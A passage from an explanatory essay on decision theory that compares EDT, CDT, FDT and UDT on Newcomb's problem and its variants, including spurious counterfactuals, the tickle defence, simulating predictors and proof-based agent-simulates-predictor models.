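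In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that this is a problem for EDT. Many philosophers and mathematicians reject the assumption that probabilities conditional on zero-probability events must be undefined. And even if an act's value is undefined, he sees no reason why the agent must choose an act whose value is defined.

The difficulty takes a different form when an agent reasons by proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies a version of UDT by Vladimir Slepnev in which an agent A lives in a deterministic universe U and has the source code of both. A searches for proofs, in a formal system of arithmetic, of statements such as "if A takes this action, U yields this much utility". Once it has a proof for every action, it takes the action with the highest proven utility.

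In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. An agent that can prove it won't take an action can therefore prove anything at all about what would follow if it did. These proofs are called spurious counterfactuals. The standard example is a universe that yields 5 for one action and 10 for the other. The agent should obviously take the 10, but it may reason as follows:

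1. "If I take the 5, I get 5" has a proof, because the universe's code guarantees it.
2. Suppose there were also a proof that I take the 5.
3. Then there would be a proof that I don't take the 10, and so a proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0".
4. My search would find that proof before the correct one, "if I take the 10, I get 10". I would compare 5 with 0 and take the 5.
5. So if there is a proof that I take the 5, I do take the 5.

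Löb's theorem states that if the formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that it takes the 5, and then takes it. Step 4 works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which it searches, so too much self-knowledge causes the mistake. The example has no predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would make the corresponding error if it proved that it takes both boxes and then inferred that taking one box would yield nothing.

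Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before it considers consequences, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action, which makes the proven statement false. A sound formal system proves only true statements, so no such proof can exist, and the agent goes on to compare its options without spurious counterfactuals.

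For a class of simple agents, Benson-Tilsen shows that the only safe method is equivalent to this one. His agents test possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and store the first one for which they find a proof. If an agent tests 0 first for the better action and 5 first for the worse one, it gets 5. If it tests the highest possible utility first for both, it gets 10. With that order, if the agent proved it wouldn't take some action, that action would look as good as possible, and the agent would take it. Given only the lists of actions and possible utilities, no other search order guarantees the best result.

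Benson-Tilsen calls the method unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It's also unclear whether a UDT agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. When the agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, spurious counterfactuals become the problem of dividing zero by zero, and a rule to take any action that has probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitely small value. He suggests that agents need a theory of logical uncertainty, which would let them be unsure of things that follow from what they know.

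Still, the method shows that an agent can choose well without being able to prove what it will choose. A predictor with more computing power may already know the agent's choice. Benson-Tilsen gives the universe's program a stronger oracle than the agent's, so the program can always run the agent. This kind of advantage makes one-boxing the better choice in Newcomb's problem.

### Being certain of one's theory

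Most agents are surer of how they decide than of what they will decide. Schwarz objects that whenever an FDT agent compares acts, it is certain that it follows FDT and holds this fixed while asking what would happen if FDT recommended each act. But what FDT recommends is a mathematical fact, so at most one of these suppositions can be true and the rest are impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so "If FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would contain a round square" would be as acceptable as "the opaque box would be empty". This is much the same difficulty as that of spurious counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat how to reason from such suppositions as the main open problem of their theory.

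Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Some possible agents one-box and others two-box, so neither supposition is impossible. Some of these agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that matters. He assumes that Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for holding the agent's theory fixed, but says they don't give it.

In Newcomb's problem this change makes little difference. A reliable predictor would probably have recognized an agent of the one-boxing kind and filled the box, so the agent still has a reason to take one box, although Schwarz himself would take both. The change matters more when other people follow the same theory. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent is deciding whether to have children, which would make its life miserable. Its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against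 having children, the agent would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them despite the misery. If the agent supposes only that it is itself the kind that remains childless, its father's decision need not change.

The objection seems right that an agent can reason about being a one-boxer without holding its theory fixed, but there is probably a reason to hold it fixed in some cases. Dai wanted the agent to count its effects on other programs that compute the same output. When the agent supposes that FDT recommends A, it supposes a change in all of those programs at once. If it instead supposes "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", it avoids supposing something impossible, but it needs a separate account of which programs change with it.

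### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT have argued that if an agent knows itself well enough, its choice gives it no further evidence about anything the choice doesn't cause. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed this "tickle defence" to explain why an EDT agent could smoke in the smoking lesion problem, but it also applies to Newcomb's problem. Huttegger illustrates it with a person who feels a tickle in their left little finger whenever the predictor has filled the box. Once the person has checked for the tickle, their choice gives them no more evidence about the box, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

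Real players feel no such tickle, but Eells argued that a rational player has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is a full description of their own beliefs and desires. Some feature of the player must allow the predictor to forecast the choice, and Eells assumed that this feature can influence a rational player's choice only through those beliefs and desires. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), this means that once an agent deciding whether to smoke knows its beliefs and desires for certain, smoking is independent of the lesion, and EDT recommends smoking.

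Suppose a predictor can detect whether people lean toward taking one box or both. It fills the box for 90% of those who lean toward one box and 10% of those who lean toward both, and most people act as they lean. Someone who hasn't noticed their own leaning can treat their choice as strong evidence about the box. But someone who knows they lean toward one box puts the probability of a full box at 0.9 whatever they do. For this person *a* = *b* = 0.9, so the expected value of two-boxing is $901,000, compared with $900,000 for one-boxing.

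Neal would deny that this person faces a valid Newcomb problem. He allows a small group of unusual participants to break his conditions, but not participants who follow a decision procedure the problem is supposed to test. So if following EDT properly means knowing one's own metatickle, a case in which this knowledge removes the dependence can't test EDT.

Even on Eells's assumptions, the dependence may not disappear. Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps revising *x*, its probability of two-boxing, in favor of whichever act EDT currently rates higher. The difference *a* − *b* shrinks toward zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. For illustration, let *a* − *b* = 3.92 × *x*(1 − *x*), which peaks at 0.98 when *x* is one half. An undecided agent starts well above the 0.001 threshold, so it moves toward one-boxing until *a* − *b* falls to 0.001.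 Below that, it would move back toward two-boxing, so it settles at the threshold, with about one chance in 3,900 of taking both boxes. Only an agent that began almost certain of two-boxing would end up two-boxing. At the threshold, EDT rates the two acts equally but CDT still forbids one-boxing, so the theories still disagree.

Huttegger replies that a thoughtful agent has no reason to stop deliberating when the two acts look equally good, because it has more to learn about itself as long as its choice is still evidence about the box. He therefore lets *a* and *b* keep moving toward each other, and assumes that once they are equal they stay equal. The agent may drift toward one-boxing at first, but eventually *a* − *b* falls below the threshold and stays there, and the agent settles on two-boxing. This repairs Skyrms's model, but only by assuming that self-examination removes all the dependence,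 which is much of what the defence needed to show. Huttegger claims only a partial reconciliation, and allows that the theories may still conflict if the agent expects not to be fully effective.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* also objects that independence between act and circumstances guarantees the right choice only when the rational act is better in every circumstance. For a two-boxer, Newcomb's problem meets this condition, so the objection affects the defence mainly in other cases.

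Yudkowsky and Soares offer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A termite infestation would cost the agent $1,000,000, and an honest and reliable predictor finds out whether the agent's house has one. The predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or it has termites and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Knowing all its own beliefs and desires doesn't change this, since they have no bearing on the termites and the letter still links paying to a termite-free house. The agent refuses only if its probability of paying is exactly zero. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with James Joyce that a theory isn't correct if it works only when someone else has found the right act and trained the agent to be certain of it.

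The tickle defence also fails against a predictor that runs the agent's code. The agent's beliefs and desires are all contained in S and X, which it may know perfectly. But until it has worked out what S returns on X, each possible output is paired with a matching forecast, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Once it has worked this out, it is certain of its choice, and probabilities conditional on the other option are no longer defined, so it cannot compare the two. The agent therefore never has a description of itself that leaves both choices open and makes the forecast independent of them.

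## Predictors that use statistics and predictors that simulate the agent

A predictor that runs the agent's code has everything it needs to forecast the choice. At the other extreme, a predictor may know nothing about how this agent decides and rely on what similar people have done. Neal concludes that you should take both boxes when the forecast comes from statistics and one box when it comes from a simulation of your thoughts, and that CDT gives the right answer in both cases.

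### Forecasting from categories

Neal's statistical predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts about them. One category might contain people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four attributes and their opposites give 16 categories. An attribute can help predict a person's choice without causing it. Height, for example, is a clue to a person's sex.

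The predictor needs to know the size of each category and what share of the people in it take one box. Asking people what they would do is unreliable, so Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor who tells a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem, fakes a record of accuracy, and watches what they choose. If their choices make the claimed accuracy unachievable, the predictor tries a new sample with a lower claim, and repeats this until the claim matches the accuracy it can achieve. It then tells later participants its true accuracy.

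Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. It can equalize these figures by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one, which gives 77% accuracy for both one-boxers and two-boxers. That is well above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

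Nobody seems to have run such a scheme. The closest example Neal reports is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They gave 40 people a series of prisoner's dilemmas, followed by a Newcomb problem in which a program had supposedly predicted their choice from their earlier answers. Of the 40, 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

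Participants can know a lot about the predictor's method without making the problem invalid. The table gives some of Neal's results for a 70% accurate predictor that uses two categories. Where participants don't know how common one-boxing is, he assumes they start with no idea.

| What the participant knows | Probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice they make |
|---|---|
| All the statistics, but not their own category | 0.70 |
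| Their own category, and that the two categories are equal in size | 0.70 |
| Their own category, and that the categories contain 80% and 20% of people | 0.72 in the larger, 0.63 in the smaller |
| Their own category (the two being equal in size), and whether they have a private trait that 20% of people share | 0.56 with the trait, 0.73 without |
| Their own category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it | None: the box is equally likely to be full whichever choice they make |

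Neal quotes a story from Viger, Hefer and Viger that illustrates the last row. An oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so before she chooses she can work out that the opaque box is empty. She takes both boxes, which is the right choice given that information, though Viger and his colleagues seem to be making fun of her for it.

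### The case for two-boxing

Neal starts from the smoking lesion problem, where almost everyone agrees that you should smoke. EDT can give the same answer using the tickle defence, so he changes the story to block that defence. In his version, everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, and the lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. No desire reveals the lesion in advance, so the decision itself is evidence about the lesion. Neal thinks you should still smoke. Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because a realistic one would also have to cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it.

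He then introduces the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. Suppose it has found by sampling that 80% of adults in Toronto make the same choice. It fills every opaque box if the majority take one box, and leaves every opaque box empty if the majority take both. You are a typical Torontonian who knows the 80% figure but not which choice it refers to, so you give each possibility a probability of one half. If you take one box, the probability that yours is full becomes

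0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If you take both boxes, the probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 becomes 0.2. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But all the opaque boxes in Toronto have the same contents, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect more money than two-boxers do only because both groups treat their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

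With individual forecasts, one-boxers do end up richer on average, but Neal thinks the same reasoning applies. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is 80% accurate and might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. You don't know which facts matter or how they are connected with your choice. If you knew the full causal explanation, you would take both boxes. This is true for every possible explanation, so Neal concludes that you should take both without knowing which one is correct. He suspects that one-boxers go wrong because there are too many possible causes to picture clearly.

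Ahmed answers, in a passage Neal quotes, that you face a different problem once you know the causes. Your choice is evidence of what is in the box only until you learn the causes. It can therefore be rational to one-box before you learn them and to two-box afterwards, and assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

Neal supports this argument with an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which a $500 test would reveal the gene behind the predictor's forecast. Neal argues that since you would take both boxes whatever the result, you might as well take both now and save the fee. An evidentialist can reply that, with an 80% accurate predictor and an even chance of a full box, one-boxing without the test is worth $800,000, while taking the test and then both boxes is worth only $501,000 before the fee. An EDT agent would refuse even a free test, unless agreeing to it were good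 evidence of a full box. Someone who already accepts EDT probably won't change their mind because of this, though refusing free information does look odd.

### What UDT does with other people's statistics

A predictor that uses categories has records of other people and doesn't consult S, the UDT agent's program. If none of those people run UDT, they would have made the same choices whatever S returned.

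If the predictor always fills the box for a UDT agent's category, or always leaves it empty, *a* and *b* are equal and the agent should take both boxes. The same is true against a predictor with a fixed, mistaken belief about the agent's theory. If the predictor instead learns that the agent runs UDT and looks up how other UDT agents chose in the same situation, its forecast depends on what S returns, so the agent should take one box. In this example, the predictor's ignorance of the agent's theory changes which choice is rational.

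A small dependence can be enough to favor one-boxing. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxers in a sample of 1,000 people, two of whom decided by computing the same function as S. Then *a* − *b* is 0.002, and one-boxing is better by $1,000. But if the predictor goes by the majority and 700 of the other people took one box, those two can't change the forecast, and the agent should take both boxes.

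The answer also depends on what UDT's mathematical intuition counts as a consequence of the agent's output. If S returns "one-box", that might suggest the arguments for one-boxing are strong, which would make ordinary people more likely to have found them convincing. An agent that counts this as a consequence of its output will reason much like an EDT agent, and may take one box.

Neal raises a similar question about FDT. If an FDT agent takes both boxes against a statistical predictor, FDT's defenders can no longer claim that it makes people rich where CDT leaves them poor. If the agent takes one box, it has to imagine that past participants' choices vary with its own output, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". It seems better for defenders of FDT and UDT to accept two-boxing here, because they criticize CDT for ignoring a real dependence between the agent's procedure and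 the forecast, and this case has no such dependence.

### When the forecast is a simulation

Neal doubts that categories could give an accuracy of, say, 99.99%. Someone's choice may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To allow for such things, the predictor would have to measure the person's brain in great detail and simulate their thoughts and the room they are sitting in. It would need a working copy of their decision procedure but, like the sealed machine, wouldn't need to know which decision theory the procedure follows.

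On a functionalist view, having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious too. It would have the same thoughts as the original and seem to see two boxes. While deliberating, you therefore can't tell whether you are the real participant, whose box the predictor has already filled or left empty, or the simulation, whose choice will determine what the predictor does. Neal points out that the philosopher David Lewis discussed prediction by replica in 1979 without mentioning this uncertainty.

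The table shows how much the real participant gets, assuming the predictor follows the simulation's choice.

| Your choice | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are simulated; the real person takes one box | You are simulated; the real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

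If you are real, taking one box costs $1,000. If you are the simulation, it gains the real person $1,000,000. With even odds of being either, the expected advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT's margin in favor of one-boxing doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 times the accuracy. For an accurate predictor, that is nearly twice CDT's margin, because EDT also takes into account how likely the other version of you is to make the same choice.

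One-boxing can be better even if you are probably not the simulation. If *s* is your probability of being the simulation, one-boxing is better when *s* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *s*) × $1,000, that is, when *s* is greater than 1/1,001.

If, as a simulation, you wouldn't care about the real participant, you should decide as if you were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the two of you have nearly identical thoughts and you can never be sure that you aren't the real one. If simulations aren't conscious, you know that you are real, and Neal would treat the case like statistical prediction. He also grants that if you might be a simulation, this may not be a Newcomb problem, because you can't be confident that the predictor has already set up the boxes.

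A UDT agent chooses what S returns wherever S runs, so it takes one box as long as it cares about the real payout. It does this even if it knows that the simulation feels nothing and knows whether it is the real agent or the simulation.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Neal first published the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), where he used it to show that a fantastic assumption can have easily overlooked consequences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed a similar idea in his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). When readers objected that quantum randomness makes brains unpredictable, he replied that the paradox would still arise if the predictor knew the brain's quantum state.

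It may be impossible to copy that state because, under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. In a 2013 book that Neal cites, Aaronson also calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete". The term comes from complexity theory, where solving a complete problem would let you solve every other problem in its class. Similarly, anyone who could reliably predict this one choice would have to be able to predict you in general.

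Neal thinks a predictor could perhaps make a rougher copy of a person that would be conscious but, for some people, would quite often choose differently from the original. This difficulty doesn't arise for an agent that runs on a digital computer. Neal accepts that a predictor could copy such an agent exactly, run the copy in the same artificial environment and predict its choice perfectly, though he says this is not the standard Newcomb problem.

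*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum essay by a mathematics student who hadn't seen these versions, reaches the same result. The agent assigns a 50% chance to being the simulation and, in either case, a 50% chance to its counterpart taking one box. One-boxing is then worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750, so the difference is again $499,500. The essay applies the same reasoning to counterfactual mugging with a prize of $1,000,000 and concludes that a CDT agent should hand over the $100. Its author admits that the argument may fail if the simulation has no reason to care about its real counterpart.

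One reader objected that a theory in which choices affect earlier forecasts is no longer CDT. The author replied that the predictor first scans agent A and runs a copy, agent B. B chooses, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and then A chooses. Only B's choice affects the forecast, and B chooses before the forecast is made, so there is no backward causation. That seems right, and it means CDT one-boxes here only because the agent might be B.

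### Several unreliable simulations

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks more generally whether beliefs about being a simulation can lead CDT to the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. An example from Neal suggests that they can, but are not guaranteed to. In it, the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority, and every version of the participant independently takes one box with probability *p*.

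You are the real participant with probability ¼, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. You are one of the simulations with probability ¾, but then your choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

This is zero when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6,000. One solution is *p* ≈ 0.99983, which also maximises the real participant's expected winnings, at $1,000,000.08. The extra eight cents come from the small chance that the real participant takes both boxes while most of the simulations take one. Neal argues that this refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must always make the same choice.

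The formula also allows a much worse outcome. If you expect the other versions of you almost always to take both boxes, the simulations will hardly ever disagree, so the advantage of taking one box is negative and you should take both too. If every version reasons this way, the real participant gets only $1,000. CDT by itself doesn't rule out that starting expectation. A UDT agent compares whole policies, so it would choose *p* ≈ 0.99983 if each run could randomise independently. If S had to return the same output in every run, the agent would take one box.

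### Whether accurate prediction requires simulation

CDT gives an agent no reason to one-box without the premise that an accurate predictor must simulate the agent. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* defends this premise by arguing that an agent could make its choice unpredictable by basing it on any internal process the predictor can't follow. For example, a person who tries to choose "at random" draws on so much of their brain's state that a predictor would probably have to simulate most of the brain.

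Some programs can be predicted without being run. If a function carries out a million steps of arithmetic, discards the result and returns 42, a programmer can learn the output by reading the last line. CDT's argument for one-boxing requires a simulation that could mistake itself for the real agent, and a one-line summary can't do that, even if one could argue that the programmer has in effect run the function because "return 42" is the only part that affects the output.

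A UDT agent might be predictable in a similar way. If a predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and estimates *a* − *b* to be well above 0.001, it can deduce without simulating the agent that the agent will take one box. A CDT agent that was certain its predictor used only such deductions would know that it wasn't a simulation, so it would take both boxes. A UDT agent would still take one box if a different output from S would have led the predictor to a different conclusion.

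The ignorance assumption rules out this predictor because the predictor's method relies on knowing the agent's theory. An agent that made the assumption would have to explain a near-perfect record some other way, perhaps by simulation, but would still take one box.

### Changing the procedure before or after the examination

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code will turn itself into a one-boxer before a predictor scans and simulates it, for the same reason that it accepts an early offer to bind itself. A UDT agent would take one box anyway, so it doesn't need to change.

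The same rewrite can be a mistake against a predictor that uses categories, even if the agent makes it before the examination. The rewrite doesn't change the agent's birthplace or height, so the forecast stays the same and the new one-boxer loses $1,000. The rewrite helps only if it changes something the predictor measures.

A CDT agent might rewrite itself to take one box if the predictor scans it after the rewrite, and both boxes if the scan came before, because according to CDT, switching to one box has no benefit once the scan is over. The resulting agent would treat two equally accurate predictors differently because they scanned it at different times, which seems arbitrary.

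An agent might also try to cheat by appearing to be a one-boxer during the scan and then rewriting itself to take both boxes. If it already has this plan when the predictor scans it, an accurate simulation will carry out the plan too, and the box will be empty. The same happens if the agent changes its mind by reasoning in the deliberation room, because the simulation goes through the same reasoning.

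A change from outside is different. Suppose that, after the forecast, a programmer replaces the agent's code with UDT, and the predictor could not have foreseen this. The forecast then depends on the old code, which the predictor may have known completely, not on the code that now makes the choice. If the new agent knows what happened, it should take both boxes. It gets $1,001,000 if the old code was a one-boxer and $1,000 if it was a two-boxer. If the predictor had foreseen the replacement and simulated the new code instead, the agent should take one box.

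## A predictor that knows the agent can compute its prediction

In most of the cases so far, the agent had to choose without knowing the prediction. An agent with enough computing power might be able to work it out first by simulating the predictor. In one version of Newcomb's problem, this ability costs a UDT agent $999,000, apparently because the predictor knows that the agent runs UDT. This loss is the best reason to want the ignorance assumption to be true.

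### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher, the author of the book *Good and Real*, proposed this version in April 2010 under the name "agent simulates predictor". He says that he distilled it from prisoner's dilemmas that Dai and others had already discussed. It goes as follows:

1. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It knows only in general terms that the agent runs UDT and has a great deal of computing power.
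2. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, and does so before choosing.
3. The simulation ends in one forecast or the other. The agent gives that forecast a probability of 1, and this stays at 1 whichever act the agent supposes itself to choose. So *a* and *b* are equal.
4. Since *a* − *b* is zero, two-boxing is better by $1,000, and the agent takes both boxes.
5. The predictor can follow steps 2 to 4 without any simulation, because they use only general facts about UDT and the agent's computing power. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes.
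6. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The predictor's forecast is correct, and the agent correctly simulates the predictor making it. But an agent with a different decision theory would get $1,000,000 if the predictor could deduce that it takes one box.

Steps 3 and 5 are consistent, though some readers thought they contradicted each other because the forecast stays fixed in step 3 but responds to the agent's choice in step 5. In step 5, the forecast follows from how the agent decides, whereas in step 3 the agent already has the forecast and asks only whether its probability changes with the act. The simulation would have ended differently if the agent's procedure had been one that takes a single box here, but the agent's calculation doesn't take this into account.

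An agent that has computed the forecast is in much the same position as one that looks into two transparent boxes. UDT handles transparent boxes well but fails here because Dai's algorithm is updateless only about the observations in its input X. The result of a simulation isn't in X. The agent reaches it by reasoning, and the mathematical intuition treats whatever the agent has worked out as settled.

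### What the predictor's ignorance would change

Under the ignorance assumption, the predictor doesn't know that the agent runs UDT, which was part of step 1, so it has to base its forecast on something else. Suppose half of all ignorant predictors fill the box and half leave it empty, for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. The agent computes the forecast, takes both boxes either way, and gets $501,000 on average. With Drescher's predictor it gets $1,000, so it would gain an average of $500,000 from the predictor's ignorance.

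That gain comes entirely from the predictor's ignorance. The agent's belief that the predictor is ignorant adds nothing, since the agent takes both boxes with or without that assumption. If the assumption is false, the agent will find out, because its simulation of the predictor will include the predictor's reasoning about UDT.

The assumption also hides too little from the predictor to protect the agent. A predictor that has never heard of UDT can still predict two-boxing if it knows that the agent can compute any forecast and will then take whichever option pays more. That description also fits a CDT agent with the same computing power. The assumption would have to hide the agent's computing power or its habit of acting on what it computes.

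### Two models with formal proofs

Drescher's version is informal, and it isn't obvious what a predictor can deduce from "a general understanding" of the agent. Two models make this precise by having both the agent and the predictor search for mathematical proofs.

They use two proof systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs, PA can prove statements about what programs output. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is much stronger. It proves everything about numbers that PA proves, and also that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. PA can't prove this about ZFC, or even about itself.

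In both models the agent is a proof-searching version of UDT. It looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the act named in the first proof it finds, or takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof of one-boxing, and otherwise leaves it empty.

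One party has the stronger axioms of ZFC but can search only proofs up to some length N, while the other has only PA but can search proofs of any length. An unlimited search never ends if no proof exists, so in general the second party needs an oracle that reports when there is none. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* justifies the same feature in its own proof-based UDT by saying that the algorithm is meant to define the best choice and nobody intends to run it.

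Both results rest on the following fact. Suppose a program outputs either "one-box" or "two-box", and ZFC has a short proof that it stops within a fixed number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program outputs "one-box" if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program outputs "one-box", then it does, because PA is sound, and ZFC can prove that PA is sound. If the program does output "one-box", then writing out its run line by line until the output appears gives a proof in PA. This proof may be extremely long, since each line may have to record the computer's entire memory, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists.

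Suppose first that the predictor searches all PA proofs and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N. If N is large enough, the agent takes one box and gets the million:

1. The agent's search has a limit, so the agent is certain to stop. ZFC therefore has a short proof that PA proves the agent one-boxes exactly when the agent does one-box.
2. The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. So ZFC has a short proof that the box is full if and only if the agent takes one box, and hence that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000.
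3. The agent first looks for an act that leads to $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing does, it would take both boxes. ZFC could prove that it did, and would then prove that the payout was both $1,001,000 and $1,000. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof. The same argument rules out proofs that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000 or that two-boxing leads to $1,000,000.
4. The agent next looks for an act that leads to $1,000,000. It finds the proof from step 2 that one-boxing does, and takes one box.
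5. The agent's run has a finite number of steps, so PA can copy it out. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

Now swap the proof systems, so that the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches all PA proofs. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000:

1. The predictor is certain to stop, so PA can copy out its run and prove what it forecasts.
2. Suppose the predictor fills the box. PA proves that it does, and so proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If the agent acted instead on a proof that *one-boxing* leads to $1,001,000, it would get only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. So the agent takes both boxes.
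3. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. PA proves this too, and so proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000. If the agent acted on a proof of any higher payout, or on a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000, PA would again have proved something false. So the agent takes both boxes.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. ZFC can prove this quickly, because it can prove that PA is sound.
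5. The predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | One box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The predictor has the agent's complete program in both models, since it searches for proofs about that program, and its forecast is correct in both. The predictor's access to the code therefore can't explain why the agent loses the million. The difference is that an agent with ZFC can prove that the predictor's proofs are reliable, and so that the forecast will match its choice, while an agent with PA can only compute the forecast and treat it as given.

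Neither predictor has to recognise the program as UDT. Each mechanically searches for a proof about a piece of text, much as the sealed machine mechanically runs a piece of text. On the definition used here, the ignorance assumption could be true of the ZFC predictor, and the agent would still get only $1,000. The proof search seems to mechanise the insight that the assumption was supposed to keep from the predictor, without anyone having that insight.

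### Whether the agent has reason to trust the predictor

Vladimir Slepnev, who devised the proof-searching agent that Benson-Tilsen studied, had published a very similar model of the failing case in 2011. In his model and in the one with the ZFC predictor, the agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The agent therefore can't rule out that the predictor will "prove" that the agent one-boxes, and fill the box, even if the agent actually takes both. One could argue that an agent in this position is right to take both boxes.

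That defence has some force, but the agent's beliefs are still odd. The agent proves that one-boxing would lead to $0 but doesn't prove that it would lead to $1,000,000. If this were an ordinary spurious counterfactual, one might expect the agent to prove both. Its argument seems legitimate, yet the conclusion leaves the agent with less money.

Some critics call the predictor's advantage unfair, because the predictor can prove that the agent's system is reliable but the agent can't prove the same about the predictor's. Giving each system an axiom stating that the other is consistent wouldn't fix this, because both systems would then be inconsistent. Suppose the agent's system contained a contradiction. The predictor's system could check that contradiction, and since it has an axiom saying there is none, it would be inconsistent too. But the agent's system has an axiom saying that the predictor's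 system is consistent, so it could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system this strong can do that only if it is inconsistent.

Two proof-searching parties therefore can't fully verify each other in this way. If the predictor gave up its extra axioms, the problem would go away, but only because the predictor could no longer prove what the agent does.

### The number-writing game

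*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game by Slepnev in which a UDT agent does worse than a human who hardly understands it. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, so players who write 4 and 3 get $4 and $3. Otherwise, neither player gets anything.

The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that UDT is supposed to be very good at prediction, and writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this and write 1. The agent does predict it, and writes 1 because 0 would earn nothing and any number above 1 would take the total past 10. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

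The human can safely ask for at most 9. If the human writes any number up to 9, the agent gains by keeping the total at 10 or less. If the human wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to choose 0 over 7.

A forum post, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, states more exactly the assumptions that one player predicts perfectly and the other knows it. (Despite the title, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither player has a number that is best whatever the other writes.) These assumptions don't require the agent to use UDT. A CDT agent with the same powers would also write 1, and the human could write 9 just as safely. The agent would lose here even if the ignorance assumption were true.

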